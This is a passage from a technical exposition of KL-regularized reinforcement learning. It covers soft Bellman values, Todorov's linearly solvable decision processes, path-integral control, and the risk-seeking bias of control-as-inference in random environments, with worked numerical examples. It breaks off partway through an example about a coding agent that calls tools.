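This follows from the one-step identity. A policy that follows π at state s and acts optimally afterwards gets V(s) − β KL( π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ). A policy that follows π throughout incurs this β KL loss at every state it visits. Its expected total loss is therefore β times the expected sum of the per-step KLs over its own trajectories, and the chain rule turns that sum into a total KL. The derivation also works in random environments, because the values of V still cancel on average. *Advantage Matching* proves a discounted version, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses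 the version for complete responses to show that maximizing the objective amounts to sampling accurately from p*.

In the two-token example, a model that always writes "aa" has a KL of ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats from the optimum, so its objective should be 0.228 × 0.105 = 0.024 below the optimal value. Computing the objective directly gives 1 − 0.228 × 2.303 = 0.476, which matches. The base model has a KL of 1.758 nats from the optimum and scores 0.1, a loss of 0.4.

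The identity limits how much we can infer from a nearly optimal score. If a trained model scores 0.01 below the optimum at β = 0.1, it is 0.1 nats from the optimal distribution, and the two behave much alike. At β = 0.001, the same shortfall corresponds to 10 nats. The model could then always produce an output that the optimal distribution would produce about once in 22,000 attempts.

### Soft values and ordinary values

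The recursion requires soft values, which account for the agent steering its later steps as well. Tilting each step by the base policy's ordinary expected reward ignores that later steering, although the expected reward is easier to estimate.

In the two-token model, the base model succeeds half the time after "a", so the shortcut scores "a" at 0.5 instead of 0.845. Since exp(0.5/β) = 9, the first token is "a" with probability

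0.2 × 9 / (0.2 × 9 + 0.8) = 0.692.

The policy's second-token distribution is correct because nothing follows that token. The overall success rate is 0.692 × 0.988 = 0.684, and the total KL is 1.0 nats. The objective is 0.456, which is lower than a model that always writes "aa" would get. No policy can exceed a success rate of 0.689 with 1.0 nats, so most of the loss comes from moving too little from the reference policy rather than in the wrong direction.

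The shortcut is exactly right for an agent that tilts one step and then follows the base policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues knowingly use it in their robot-control algorithm. They call this a partial optimization and repeat it, starting each time from the newly improved policy.

The shortcut can also pick the wrong branch. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the base policy finds a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets nothing. The ordinary expected rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so the shortcut favours the left branch, and its probability of going left approaches 1 as β falls to 0. An agent that can steer its second step should go right and take the reward of 1. The soft value of the right branch is 0.70 at β = 0.1, and it exceeds the left branch's value at any β below about 0.73.

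Zhou and colleagues also state that as β falls to zero, the shortcut's KL approaches ln(1/p_L) and the optimal policy's KL approaches ln(1/p_R), where p_L and p_R are the base probabilities of the left and right branches. The second limit includes only the choice of branch. By the chain rule, finding the reward within the right branch adds ln 20, or 3.0 nats, to the optimal policy's KL. If the branches are equally likely, the optimal policy has a total KL of 3.7 nats and the shortcut only 0.7. The shortcut can still have both a lower reward and a higher KL, as the paper concludes, but only when the base policy picks the left branch less than one twentieth as often as the right.

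With a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, the shortcut never reverses the order of two tokens, because both kinds of value depend only on p, the probability that the base policy goes on to succeed, and both rise with it. But the shortcut tilts the policy far too strongly where the base policy already succeeds often, and hardly at all where success is rare. When β = 0.1 and two tokens lead to success with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better one by 1.8, while the shortcut multiplies them by 55. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, the optimal factor is about 9.6 and the shortcut's is 1.09.

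Zhou and colleagues' experiments with mathematics problems fit this account. They steered 8-billion-parameter Llama models using values learned by a smaller model. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, Llama 3 solved 69.1% unaided, 77.8% with ordinary values and 78.4% with soft values. The KL was 6.39 nats with ordinary values and 2.65 with soft ones. On MATH, which contains competition problems, ordinary values raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 43.9% to 45.3% at 26.8 nats, while soft values raised it to 46.7% at 8.69 nats. Soft values were thus slightly more accurate than ordinary values at a much lower KL. Part of the difference may come from training, because the earlier methods that use ordinary values also learn them from a fixed dataset and with a different loss function.

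The learned soft values were also far from exact. At the paper's usual KL coefficient of 0.1, the exact optimal policy would solve a problem 99.5% of the time even if the base model solved it only 1% of the time.

Errors in the estimated values can add up over a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a base policy that picks uniformly among three letters, and a rule that forbids one of them. The estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is "a". If ε is 0.1, the agent writes "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The resulting KL is 0.0011 nats per letter, which adds up to 1.1 nats over a thousand letters.

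In another of their examples, the actions are coin flips, the reward is the fraction of ones, and β is 1 divided by the number of flips. The estimated value is correct but arrives one step late, so it doesn't help choose the current action. The agent therefore follows the base policy and loses about 0.12 of a possible 0.62, no matter how long the sequence is.

Rohatgi and colleagues also identify a case where errors do not build up in this way. If the estimates are the exact values for some slightly wrong reward, the error in the output depends only on the error in the estimates, not on the length of the response. Because of the telescoping, such estimates cancel at every intermediate step, so the agent samples exactly from a tilt by the wrong reward.

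### High and low prices

As β grows, V approaches the ordinary expected reward of the base policy. As β falls to zero, V approaches the maximum over the actions that the base policy sometimes takes, and the soft Bellman recursion becomes the ordinary one. Rosas and colleagues treat the two extremes as ends of a single family. Near them, simple approximations hold for a one-step choice:

- at a high price, V ≈ E_π₀[f] + Var_π₀(f)/(2β);
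- at a low price, V ≈ max f − β ln(1/p), where p is the base probability of the best options.

In the formula for a large KL coefficient, the agent gains from steering only if the base policy's outcomes vary in score. The formula for a small coefficient includes a penalty for restricting the agent to the best options. If several options tie for best, they keep their relative probabilities from the base policy, so the limiting policy can still be random.

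The two-token model goes from one extreme to the other over a narrow range of prices:

| KL price β | Success rate | Total KL (nats) | V(start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.0005 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.159 |
| 0.228 | 0.900 | 1.758 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.298 | 0.770 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 2.303 | 0.977 |

The transition is abrupt because the odds of success are proportional to exp(1/β). Below β = 0.1, the policy hardly changes, and V rises mainly because the same KL incurs a smaller penalty. The total KL levels off at ln 10, the KL of a model that always outputs "aa".

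### When there is no last step

If a task has no fixed end, there is no last step from which to start the recursion. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) handles this case by discounting the future with a factor γ below 1. The theory covers any strongly convex penalty on the policy, including the KL penalty.

We can solve the recursion by guessing V for every state, applying the recursion to get a new guess, and repeating. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any state. Discounting reduces the difference in Q to at most γd. Because V is a log of averaged exponentials, raising every Q by γd raises V by exactly γd, and raising some Q values by less can't raise V by more. The new guesses therefore differ by at most γd. This makes the update a *contraction*, so it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from any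 starting guess. At γ = 0.99, about 460 updates reduce the error a hundredfold. The optimal policy is also unique, whereas an ordinary decision process can have several optimal policies.

Without discounting, we can only conclude from the same argument that the value estimates move no further apart. This doesn't matter for episodes of at most H steps, because H updates give the exact values. For tasks that never end, *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) argues separately that the updates converge when the KL penalty is measured against a fixed base policy.

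Real algorithms make errors in each update. Geist and colleagues bound the effect of these errors, and the bound is the same as for ordinary dynamic programming, "no better nor worse". So their theory shows that a KL penalty does not harm convergence, but it doesn't explain why regularized algorithms often perform well in practice. KL-Regularised Q-Learning adds a result about partial updates toward the tilted policy computed from the current policy's soft action values. If, in every state, a new policy is at least as close to that tilted policy in KL as the current policy is, then the new policy is at least as good as the current one.

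Geist and colleagues also bound how much ordinary reward the agent loses because of the penalty. For a KL penalty, the loss is at most β ln(1/p_min)/(1 − γ), where p_min is the smallest probability that the base policy gives to any action. With four equally likely actions, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.4. This is informative if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, since the total can then be as high as 100. The bound is useless for a language model, which gives some tokens a probability of 10⁻¹² or less. Because π* maximizes the objective, a better bound is available. The expected reward of π* is at least any other policy's expected reward minus β times that policy's total KL. In the two-token model, comparing π* with the policy that always writes "aa" guarantees a success rate of at least 0.476, and the true rate is 0.9.

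An agent can avoid this loss of reward by updating the base policy. Geist and colleagues analyse algorithms that penalise each new policy for its KL divergence from the previous one. In a deterministic environment, each round of exact optimisation multiplies a trajectory's probability by exp(R(τ)/β), up to normalisation. Two rounds with penalty coefficient β therefore give the same policy as one round with coefficient β/2 from the original base policy.

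In the two-token model, the second round raises the success rate from 0.9 to 0.9986. The penalized KL is 1.758 nats in the first round and 0.098 in the second, for a total of 1.856, but the final model's KL from the original base model is 2.289 nats. The chain rule adds KL over the steps of a trajectory, not over successive rounds of training, so the penalized KL summed over rounds can be less than the KL from the original model.

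## Linearly solvable decision processes

Each step of the soft Bellman recursion averages exponentials and then takes a log. If we track exp(V/β) instead of V, then under certain conditions each step is only a weighted average, and we can solve the whole problem with linear equations. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) defined a class of problems that meets these conditions. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) added a continuous-time version and tested the method on larger problems.

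### Choosing the next state directly

In an ordinary decision process, the controller picks from a list of actions, such as "left" and "right", and each action comes with its own probabilities for the next state. Todorov's controller has no such list. In state x, it directly chooses the probability u(x′|x) of each next state x′. The *passive dynamics* p(x′|x) describes how the state moves when the controller does nothing. For a car on a slope, that means rolling. Each step costs

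q(x) + KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) ),

where the state cost q can be any function of the state. The controller can't jump straight to its goal, because giving probability to a move that the passive dynamics never makes would incur an infinite KL.

Todorov (2006) interprets the KL term as a payment. Before each step, the controller sets a price of ln(u/p) for every possible next state. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects money if that price is negative. The KL divergence is the expected payment.

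Todorov minimizes costs and sets the coefficient on the KL term to 1. A reward r corresponds to a cost q = −r/β, and the lowest expected future cost is v(x) = −V(x)/β.

In his simplest example, the passive dynamics is a fair coin, where heads has cost 1 and tails has cost 0. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of heads by e⁻¹ before renormalizing, so the optimal coin lands heads with probability 0.27. Its expected cost of 0.27 plus its KL of 0.11 nats from the fair coin gives a total cost of 0.38. The total would be 0.5 for the fair coin and ln 2, or 0.69, for a coin that always lands tails.

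### The linear equation

The lowest future cost satisfies

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of { KL(u‖p) + E_u[v(x′)] }.

The minimization is a one-step problem with score −v(x′) and β = 1, so exponential tilting solves it, and the minimum is −ln E_p[exp(−v(x′))]. Now define the *desirability* of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which equals exp(V(x)/β) in terms of rewards. Exponentiating both sides gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) × Σ p(x′|x) z(x′),

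and the optimal control is

u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / Σ p(y|x) z(y),

where both sums run over the possible next states. The minimum has disappeared, and the unknown values of z appear only multiplied by known numbers and added up. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, recount that a continuous-time version of this trick had been known for over thirty years without anyone using it to solve control problems.

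For example, suppose a corridor has two rooms, A next to the exit and B at the far end. Without control, a walker in A moves to the exit or to B with equal probability, and a walker in B moves to A or stays put with equal probability. Every step from a room costs 1. The exit costs nothing, so its desirability is 1. Then

z(A) = e⁻¹ × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × z(B)),

z(B) = e⁻¹ × (0.5 × z(A) + 0.5 × z(B)).

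The solution is z(A) = 0.192 and z(B) = 0.043, which correspond to future costs of 1.65 and 3.14. A walker who never steers would incur an average cost of 4 from A and 6 from B. The optimal walker goes from A to the exit with probability 0.96, and from B to A with probability 0.82.

With more rooms, we get one equation per room, and a standard linear solver solves them together. Todorov compares this with policy iteration, a method for ordinary decision processes that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Each evaluation requires solving a linear system of the same kind, so policy iteration has to solve several, while Todorov's class requires only one.

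Power iteration finds z without the solver. It starts with z = 1 everywhere, computes the right-hand sides, uses the results as the new z, and repeats. In the corridor, six rounds bring both values within 2% of the solution. The error shrinks exponentially, and faster when state costs are high or the passive dynamics often reaches an end state. On randomly generated problems, Todorov found that the number of rounds did not grow systematically with the number of states. But the layout still matters because the optimal control depends on ratios of z and each round carries information only one step. A corridor of a thousand rooms therefore needs about a thousand rounds before the ratios show which way to go from the farthest room.

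### Routers and a broken machine

The same equation can find shortest paths in a network. The passive dynamics are a random walk along the links, and each step has a state cost of ρ until the walker reaches the destination. The KL cost of following a path is bounded, so as ρ grows, the state costs dominate and v/ρ approaches the number of steps on the shortest path. In the corridor with ρ = 40, the future costs are 40.7 from A and 81.4 from B. Dividing by 40 gives 1.02 and 2.03, which round down to the true distances, 1 and 2.

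Todorov tried this on a 2003 map of 190,914 internet routers joined by 609,066 links. Distances to the chosen destination ranged from 1 to 15. With ρ = 40, the method recovered every distance exactly after rounding down, and it was about five times faster than a dynamic program adapted to the problem. If ρ is too small, the KL costs push some distances past the next whole number, and if it is too large, the desirabilities become too small for the computer to represent. At ρ = 40, a router 15 steps away already has a desirability below 10⁻²⁶⁰, and ordinary floating-point numbers lose precision near 10⁻³⁰⁸. Todorov suspected that dedicated shortest-path algorithms would be slower too, but he left a thorough comparison for later.

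Most decision problems do come with a list of actions, and Todorov approximates them by *embedding* them in his class. He looks for a passive dynamics and state costs that give each original action its original cost:

q(x) + KL( p̃(·|x,a) ‖ p(·|x) ) = cost of action a in state x,

where p̃ is the next-state distribution that the action produces. For each state, this reduces to linear equations in q and ln p. Todorov then solves the embedded problem and, in each state, takes the original action whose next-state probabilities are nearest to the optimal ones.

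Todorov's test case is a machine with 100 levels of wear, which costs more to run as it wears out. At each of 50 time steps, the owner chooses one of ten levels of spending on repairs. The embedded problem's future costs matched the true ones with an R² of 0.993, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. The resulting policy was 0.9% worse than optimal, while a random policy was 64% worse. The approximation was accurate here, but Todorov had no theoretical bound on its error. The embedded controller can choose distributions that no original action produces, so its costs tend to be too low, as he observed in a grid-world test in the 2006 paper.

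### Averaging over uncontrolled runs

We can replace each z on the right-hand side of the linear equation with its own equation, and keep going until every run has ended. This gives the *path-integral* form:

z(x) = E_p[ exp(−total state cost of the run) ],

where the average is over runs of the passive dynamics from x. We can therefore solve the control problem by watching what happens when nobody controls the system. Kappen, Gomez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, reach the same formula by tilting whole trajectories at once.

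In the corridor, half of the uncontrolled runs from A exit on the first step, each with weight e⁻¹. These runs contribute 0.184 of the average weight of 0.192, or 96%. This share is also the probability that the optimal walker exits on the first step.

Averaging the exponentials gives most of the weight to the lowest-cost runs, the ones a controller would try to reproduce. Averaging the costs first and then taking the exponential would give a smaller value. The mean cost of an uncontrolled run from A is 4, and e⁻⁴ is only 0.018.

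Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, warns that the average can converge slowly, because the passive dynamics may rarely visit low-cost states. Importance sampling can help. We simulate a policy that heads for those states, and multiply each run's weight by the ratio of its probability under the passive dynamics to its probability under that policy. Computing this ratio requires a model of the passive dynamics.

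Another option, Todorov's Z-learning, learns from single steps. After each observed move from x to x′, it shifts its estimate of z(x) slightly toward exp(−q(x)) z(x′). It learns the optimal values while the system moves passively, and stores one number per state, whereas Q-learning, a standard alternative, stores one per state-action pair. In the 2006 tests, the two methods converged equally fast on a small grid, and Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one.

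### Path-integral control in continuous time

Path-integral control began with systems that move continuously. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, considers a state that drifts and receives both random pushes of strength σ and a push u from the controller, with a penalty of ½Ru² per unit of time on u. The KL of the controller's push is ½(u/σ)² per unit of time. If R = λ/σ², the control penalty is therefore λ times the KL, which makes λ the KL-regularization coefficient. In one dimension, some λ always satisfies this condition. In several dimensions, the equation becomes linear only if the matrix of control penalties is proportional to the inverse of the noise matrix, so pushes must be penalized less in noisier directions. Stamatescu (2026), in *The response field approach to path integral control*, still needs a version of this condition, extended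 to controls whose strength varies with the state.

To choose a push, the controller simulates many uncontrolled runs, weights each by exp(−cost/λ), and takes the weighted average of their first random pushes. If the low-cost runs mostly began with a push to the left, the controller pushes left.

Kappen's test problem is a particle that must pass through one of two openings in a wall. Most uncontrolled runs hit the wall, and even with 100,000 of them, the estimated future cost was off by up to about 6. He then steered the simulated runs along the best noise-free path through each opening and corrected their weights, which reduced the largest error to about 0.1 with only 100 runs per starting point. In a variant with two narrow openings, the best controller steers between them at first and toward one only when the particle gets close, because until then the noise may push the particle toward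 one without any control effort.

Engineers now use path-integral methods on real machines. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, 2025) describes applications to cars, drones and robot arms. It also describes a four-legged robot that updates its plan 100 times a second using 30 to 50 simulated runs. The robot sometimes leans on its torso to get over a tall box, although nobody programmed it to.

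### Combining solved problems

Because the equation is linear, solutions to different problems add up. Suppose several problems have the same passive dynamics and the same state costs along the way, and differ only in the final cost fₖ. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, shows that if a new problem has the final cost

f = −ln Σ wₖ exp(−fₖ),

with fixed weights wₖ, then its desirability is Σ wₖ zₖ(x) in every state. Its optimal controller mixes the old controllers in proportion to wₖ zₖ(x).

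Suppose a robot may leave a building by the left door or the right door. The desirability of its current position is 0.3 if only the left door is allowed and 0.1 if only the right door is allowed. If both are allowed, the desirability is 0.4, and the robot's next move comes from the left-door controller with probability 3/4. The future cost falls from 1.20 for the left door alone to 0.92, since the robot needs less control when it can use whichever door it drifts toward. Todorov applied the same idea to a simulated arm with two targets. The combined controller selected a target during the movement and could switch targets if something knocked the arm off course.

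This method works for goals of the form "reach this or that", but not for new costs along the way, because those change the equation.

### Why discounting breaks the linearity

With a discount factor α below 1, the controller adds αv(x′) to the current step's cost, where before it added v(x′). Since exp(−αv) = z^α, the equation becomes

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) × E_p[ z(x′)^α ].

This equation is no longer linear, because doubling every z on the right multiplies the result by 2^α, which is less than 2. Todorov reports that repeated updates still converge quickly, but z can no longer be found with a single linear solve, and solutions can no longer be combined by adding them.

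Discounting can be read as random stopping, and it makes the equation nonlinear because the controller cannot influence that stopping. If the process continues after each step with probability α whatever the controller does, the expected future cost is αv(x′), because stopping has zero cost. This average over stopping and continuing is taken before exponentiating, so α ends up in the exponent. If the controller could also change the chance of stopping, at a KL cost, the right-hand side would contain αz(x′) + (1 − α), and the equation would be linear again.

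### The weather objection

Many problems contain such randomness. Dvijotham and Todorov write that the class requires that "the noise and the controls are interchangeable", meaning that the controller can bring about anything that could happen by chance, and vice versa. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, object that real controllers can't bring about every chance outcome. Todorov had used his method to park a car on a hill. They point out that if wind and rain also affect the car, the optimal control in his formula would have to modify the weather.

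The resulting error can be large. Suppose a boat that sets out has a one-half probability of meeting a storm, which would add a cost of 10. Todorov's controller can make calm weather almost certain at a KL cost of about 0.69 nats, so it estimates the cost of the trip as 0.69. The true average is 5. If staying in harbour costs 2, a planner who relies on the 0.69 estimate will sail, even though staying has the lower expected cost.

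Todorov acknowledged in 2009 that this is a significant limitation. Embedding reduces the problem by giving every real action its correct cost, including the machine's random wear. But the embedded controller can still choose distributions that no real action produces.

Bušić and Meyn remove the problem by splitting the state into a part that the controller influences and a part determined by nature. The next value of nature's part may depend on the current state but not on the current action, and its probabilities stay fixed. The controller incurs a KL penalty only for changing its own part. Before tilting, it averages the future value over the possible outcomes for nature's part, which gives the correct cost of 5 for the boat's trip. This average plays the same role as the average over next states in the soft action value Q, and it makes the equation nonlinear.

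They solve a differential equation instead of a linear system. The solution starts with no weight on the reward, where the passive policy is optimal, and is tracked as the weight grows, so one run gives the best policy for every weight in the range. An example with more than 1,000 states took less than an hour on a laptop. That is practical for a problem of moderate size but much slower than Todorov's method, which solved a version of the arm problem with about 20 million states in under two minutes.

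*Linearly Solvable Markov Games*, by Dvijotham and Todorov, keeps the linearity by adding an adversary who also reshapes the next-state probabilities. They state that this framework can apply to any noisy dynamical system. A parameter α, unrelated to discounting, sets the adversary's strength, and the equation is linear in exp(−(1−α)v). In the boat example, the cost rises from 0.69 without an adversary to 1.37 at α = 0.5, and approaches the correct 5 as α approaches 1. But the adversary weakens the controller's influence on everything, including the rudder, so at α close to 1 the planner accounts for the storm correctly but underestimates its ability to steer.

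In continuous time, the same restriction means that noise may act only in directions in which the controller can push. A car that can accelerate and brake but not move itself sideways violates this restriction when a crosswind pushes it. Patil judged in 2025 that, despite several attempts, nobody had satisfactorily removed the restriction to linearizable problems.

### Text generation has no weather

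A language model that writes text without tools satisfies all of these assumptions. Each token leads to exactly one next state, and different tokens lead to different states, so choosing token probabilities is the same as choosing next-state probabilities, with the same KL. The base model is the passive dynamics. There is no discount and no outside randomness. Dvijotham and Todorov describe an equivalent view of their class in this form, with deterministic transitions and a random policy.

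The state cost is zero until the response ends, when it is −reward/β. A positive reward makes this cost negative, but that does no harm, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies every z by the same factor and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The linear equation then becomes

z(text so far) = Σ π₀(token | text so far) × z(text so far + token),

with z = exp(reward/β) for a finished response. Applying it repeatedly until the end gives

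z(text so far) = E_π₀[ exp(reward/β) ],

where the average is over the base model's own completions of the text. The desirability of a partial text is therefore a property of the base model and the reward alone. We don't need to know anything about the trained model to define it.

In the two-token model with exp(1/β) = 81, the desirability is 9 at the start and 41 after a first "a". These are the same numbers that appeared inside the logs of the soft Bellman recursion. The optimal probability of a token is its base probability times the ratio of the desirability after the token to the desirability before it. For the first "a", this ratio is 41/9.

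For a real model, the linear system is far too large to write down. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and each would need its own equation. The average over completions can still be estimated, because the base model can generate samples from any partial text.

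## Reinforcement learning as inference, and what chance in the environment changes

When a language model writes without tools, the desirability of a partial text is an average over the base model's own completions. With suitably scaled rewards, that average is also a probability, and the control problem becomes one of inferring what the agent probably did, given that the episode went well. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) is the standard account of this approach. The approach leads to the soft Bellman recursion in a deterministic environment, but to a different and often bad policy when the environment involves chance.

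### Optimality variables and messages

At each step, add an imaginary event Oₜ, read as "this step was optimal", with probability

p(Oₜ | sₜ, aₜ) = exp( r(sₜ,aₜ)/β ).

A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. In an episode of fixed length, we can ensure this by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The base policy is the prior, or what we expect the agent to do before we learn anything about the outcome. Levine uses a uniform prior and notes that we can include any other prior in the reward.

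Now suppose we learn that every step was optimal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory becomes

p(τ | O) = p₀(τ) exp( R(τ)/β ) / p(O),

where p(O) is the probability that a base-policy episode is optimal throughout. This is the *posterior* over trajectories, and it is an exponential tilt by total reward.

In the two-token model with exp(1/β) = 81, subtracting 1 from every reward gives "aa" a reward of 0 and every other string a reward of −1. We can then sample from the posterior by drawing strings from the base model, always accepting "aa", and accepting any other string with probability 1/81. "aa" makes up 10% of the draws, and accepted strings of other kinds make up about 1.1%. So about one draw in nine is accepted, and 90% of the accepted strings are "aa", which matches the success rate from the recursion.

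Sampling whole episodes this way is wasteful when success is rare. *Message passing*, a standard algorithm for chains of random variables, works backward instead. Let b(s) be the probability that all remaining steps are optimal if the agent follows the base policy from s, and b(s,a) the same probability after action a. Then

b(s,a) = exp( r(s,a)/β ) × E[b(s′)],

b(s) = Σ π₀(a|s) b(s,a),

and Bayes' rule gives the posterior policy, π₀(a|s) b(s,a)/b(s). In the two-token model, b is 41/81 after a first "a" and 1/9 at the start. Taking logs and multiplying by β gives −0.155 and −0.5, which are the soft values 0.845 and 0.5 minus the 1 that we subtracted from the reward. In a deterministic environment, then, the messages are exponentiated soft values, and the posterior policy is the optimal one.

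### The objective as variational inference

The agent's objective measures how close its behaviour comes to this posterior. Take the log ratio of a policy's trajectory probability to the posterior's:

ln( p_π(τ)/p(τ|O) ) = ln( p_π(τ)/p₀(τ) ) − R(τ)/β + ln p(O).

Averaging over the policy's own trajectories and multiplying by β gives

J(π) = β ln p(O) − β KL( p_π ‖ p(·|O) ).

Since p(O) doesn't depend on π, maximizing J means minimizing the KL from the posterior. This is *variational inference*, which approximates a difficult distribution by the nearest member of a more manageable family. Here the family consists of the trajectory distributions that some policy can produce in the real environment.

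The identity holds in both deterministic and random environments. The family contains the posterior when the environment is deterministic, so the best policy reaches a KL of zero. In a random environment, the posterior usually lies outside the family, and the policy we derive from the posterior can differ from the one that minimizes the KL.

### Conditioning on good luck

Someone who hears that a friend came home rich from a casino can infer that the friend placed bets, and also that the bets won. Conditioning on success has the same double effect on trajectories. It changes the probabilities of the actions and those of the environment's responses. Taking logs of the message equation shows what happens to the soft action value:

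Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β ln E[ exp(V(s′)/β) ].

The soft Bellman recursion uses the plain average E[V(s′)] over random next states. A log of averaged exponentials suits the agent's own actions, because the agent can shift probability among them by taking a KL penalty. Applying it to random next states treats them as if the agent could choose among them too.

Suppose β = 0.1, and an agent can take a safe option that pays 0.3 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Exact conditioning values the gamble at

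0.1 × ln(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99) = 0.54,

while its expected reward is 0.01. If the base policy picks each option half the time, the two calculations give these policies:

| | Exact conditioning | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gamble | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Value of the safe option | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of gambling | 0.917 | 0.052 |
| Expected reward in reality | 0.034 | 0.285 |
| Reward minus KL charge | −0.007 | 0.236 |

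The base policy scores 0.155, so exact conditioning does worse than no optimization at all.

The 0.54 comes from the mistaken belief that the agent can control chance, the same mistake that lets Todorov's controller calm the weather. In the posterior, the gamble wins 99.6% of the time. Raising the chance that far from 1% takes 4.56 nats, which is a penalty of 0.456 at this KL weight, and 0.996 − 0.456 = 0.54. Levine describes the assumption as allowing the agent to influence the environment, but with a penalty for departing from the environment's true behaviour.

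Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more alarming case. An agent can take a safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a reward of −100 the other half. Under exact conditioning with β = 1, the shortcut has a value of 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31, although its expected reward is −49.5. An agent that discounts the future enough to value the longer route below the shortcut will take the shortcut. They also point out that no real policy can match the posterior, because a trajectory through a transition of probability ε can't have a probability above ε, however high its reward.

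Lowering the KL coefficient β makes the error worse. In the first example, exact conditioning assigns the gamble a higher value than the safe action at any β below about 0.157. As β falls to zero, that value approaches 1, the gamble's best possible outcome, while the true optimum moves toward always playing safe.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, place the posterior policy's objective in a family indexed by a number η. The agent avoids risk when η is positive and seeks it when η is negative, and η near zero gives ordinary KL-regularized control. The posterior policy is the limit as η approaches −1. At η = −0.5, the gamble would be worth 0.18. In a deterministic environment, every η gives the same stochastic policy, so the agent's own randomness does not make it risk-seeking.

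Repeating exact conditioning doesn't remove the bias. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, use each posterior policy as the next prior and prove that this converges to the optimum of a risk-sensitive objective. At β = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of gambling by 11. But the bias shrinks as β grows, so many rounds at a large β can work where a few at a small β fail. At β = 1, the gamble's value under exact conditioning is only 0.017, and after twenty rounds the agent plays safe 99.7% of the time.

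### Keeping the environment's probabilities fixed

Levine fixes this by letting only the policy vary. The approximating distribution must use the environment's true probabilities, and we look for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the posterior. This is the variational problem above, and solving it backward gives the soft Bellman recursion, with a plain average over next states. In the gambling example, even the best policy remains 2.43 nats from the posterior, because 91% of episodes are wins under the posterior and no policy can win more than 1%.

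Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had reached the same recursion while working on a different problem, predicting people's decisions from examples. They wanted the least committed distribution that matched the data, which usually means the one with the highest entropy, or the most spread out. But the entropy of actions given all the states conditions each action on states that come after it. *Causal entropy* instead adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened so far. When the number of actions is fixed, maximizing causal entropy is the same as minimizing KL from a uniform base policy. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the resulting predictions have the smallest worst-case loss among those that use only past information.

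The entropy of whole trajectories would be a poor substitute for causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer split trajectory entropy into causal entropy and the entropy of the environment's transitions, and the second part rewards an agent for actions with unpredictable results. Pressing a button that only flips a coin would add 0.69 nats, equivalent to 0.07 in reward at β = 0.1. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) presents the variational repair as an alternative to causal entropy for fixing the same problem, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses causal entropy.

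### Reward minus luck

With this repair, the total KL is still the expected sum of the per-step KLs, but the optimal distribution over trajectories is no longer a tilt by total reward.

To see what replaces it, define the luck at a step as the soft value of the state that actually followed, minus the average soft value of the states that could have followed. Let L(τ) be the sum of these differences over a trajectory. Putting Q = r + E[V(s′)] into the product of optimal action probabilities gives

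p*(τ) = p₀(τ) exp( (R(τ) − L(τ) − V(s₀))/β ).

The optimal policy reweights trajectories according to reward minus luck, where luck is the amount by which chance in the environment raises or lowers the reward relative to its expected value. For example, a gamble that wins a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and 0 otherwise, has an expected reward of 0.01. Luck is 0.99 for a win and −0.01 for a loss, so reward minus luck is 0.01 in both cases. The optimal policy therefore changes the probabilities of winning and losing gambles by the same factor, and one gamble in a hundred still wins.

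In a deterministic environment, reward minus β times the log ratio is the same for every trajectory of an optimal policy, so variation between episodes shows that training stopped short of the optimum. When the environment involves chance, the same formula gives V(s₀) + L(τ) for an optimal policy, which varies between episodes and equals V(s₀) only on average. Variation therefore no longer shows that the policy is suboptimal, and a method that fits log ratios to rewards can't bring its error to zero.

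### Agents that call unpredictable tools

This matters for language models once they call tools with unpredictable outputs, such as a web search.

Suppose a coding agent must fix a bug, and a working fix earns a reward of 1. It can search the web, which finds a working fix 20% of the time, and nothing it does afterwards affects the result. Or it can write its own fix, which the base model gets right 10% of the time. The base model picks each approach half the time, and β is 0.1.

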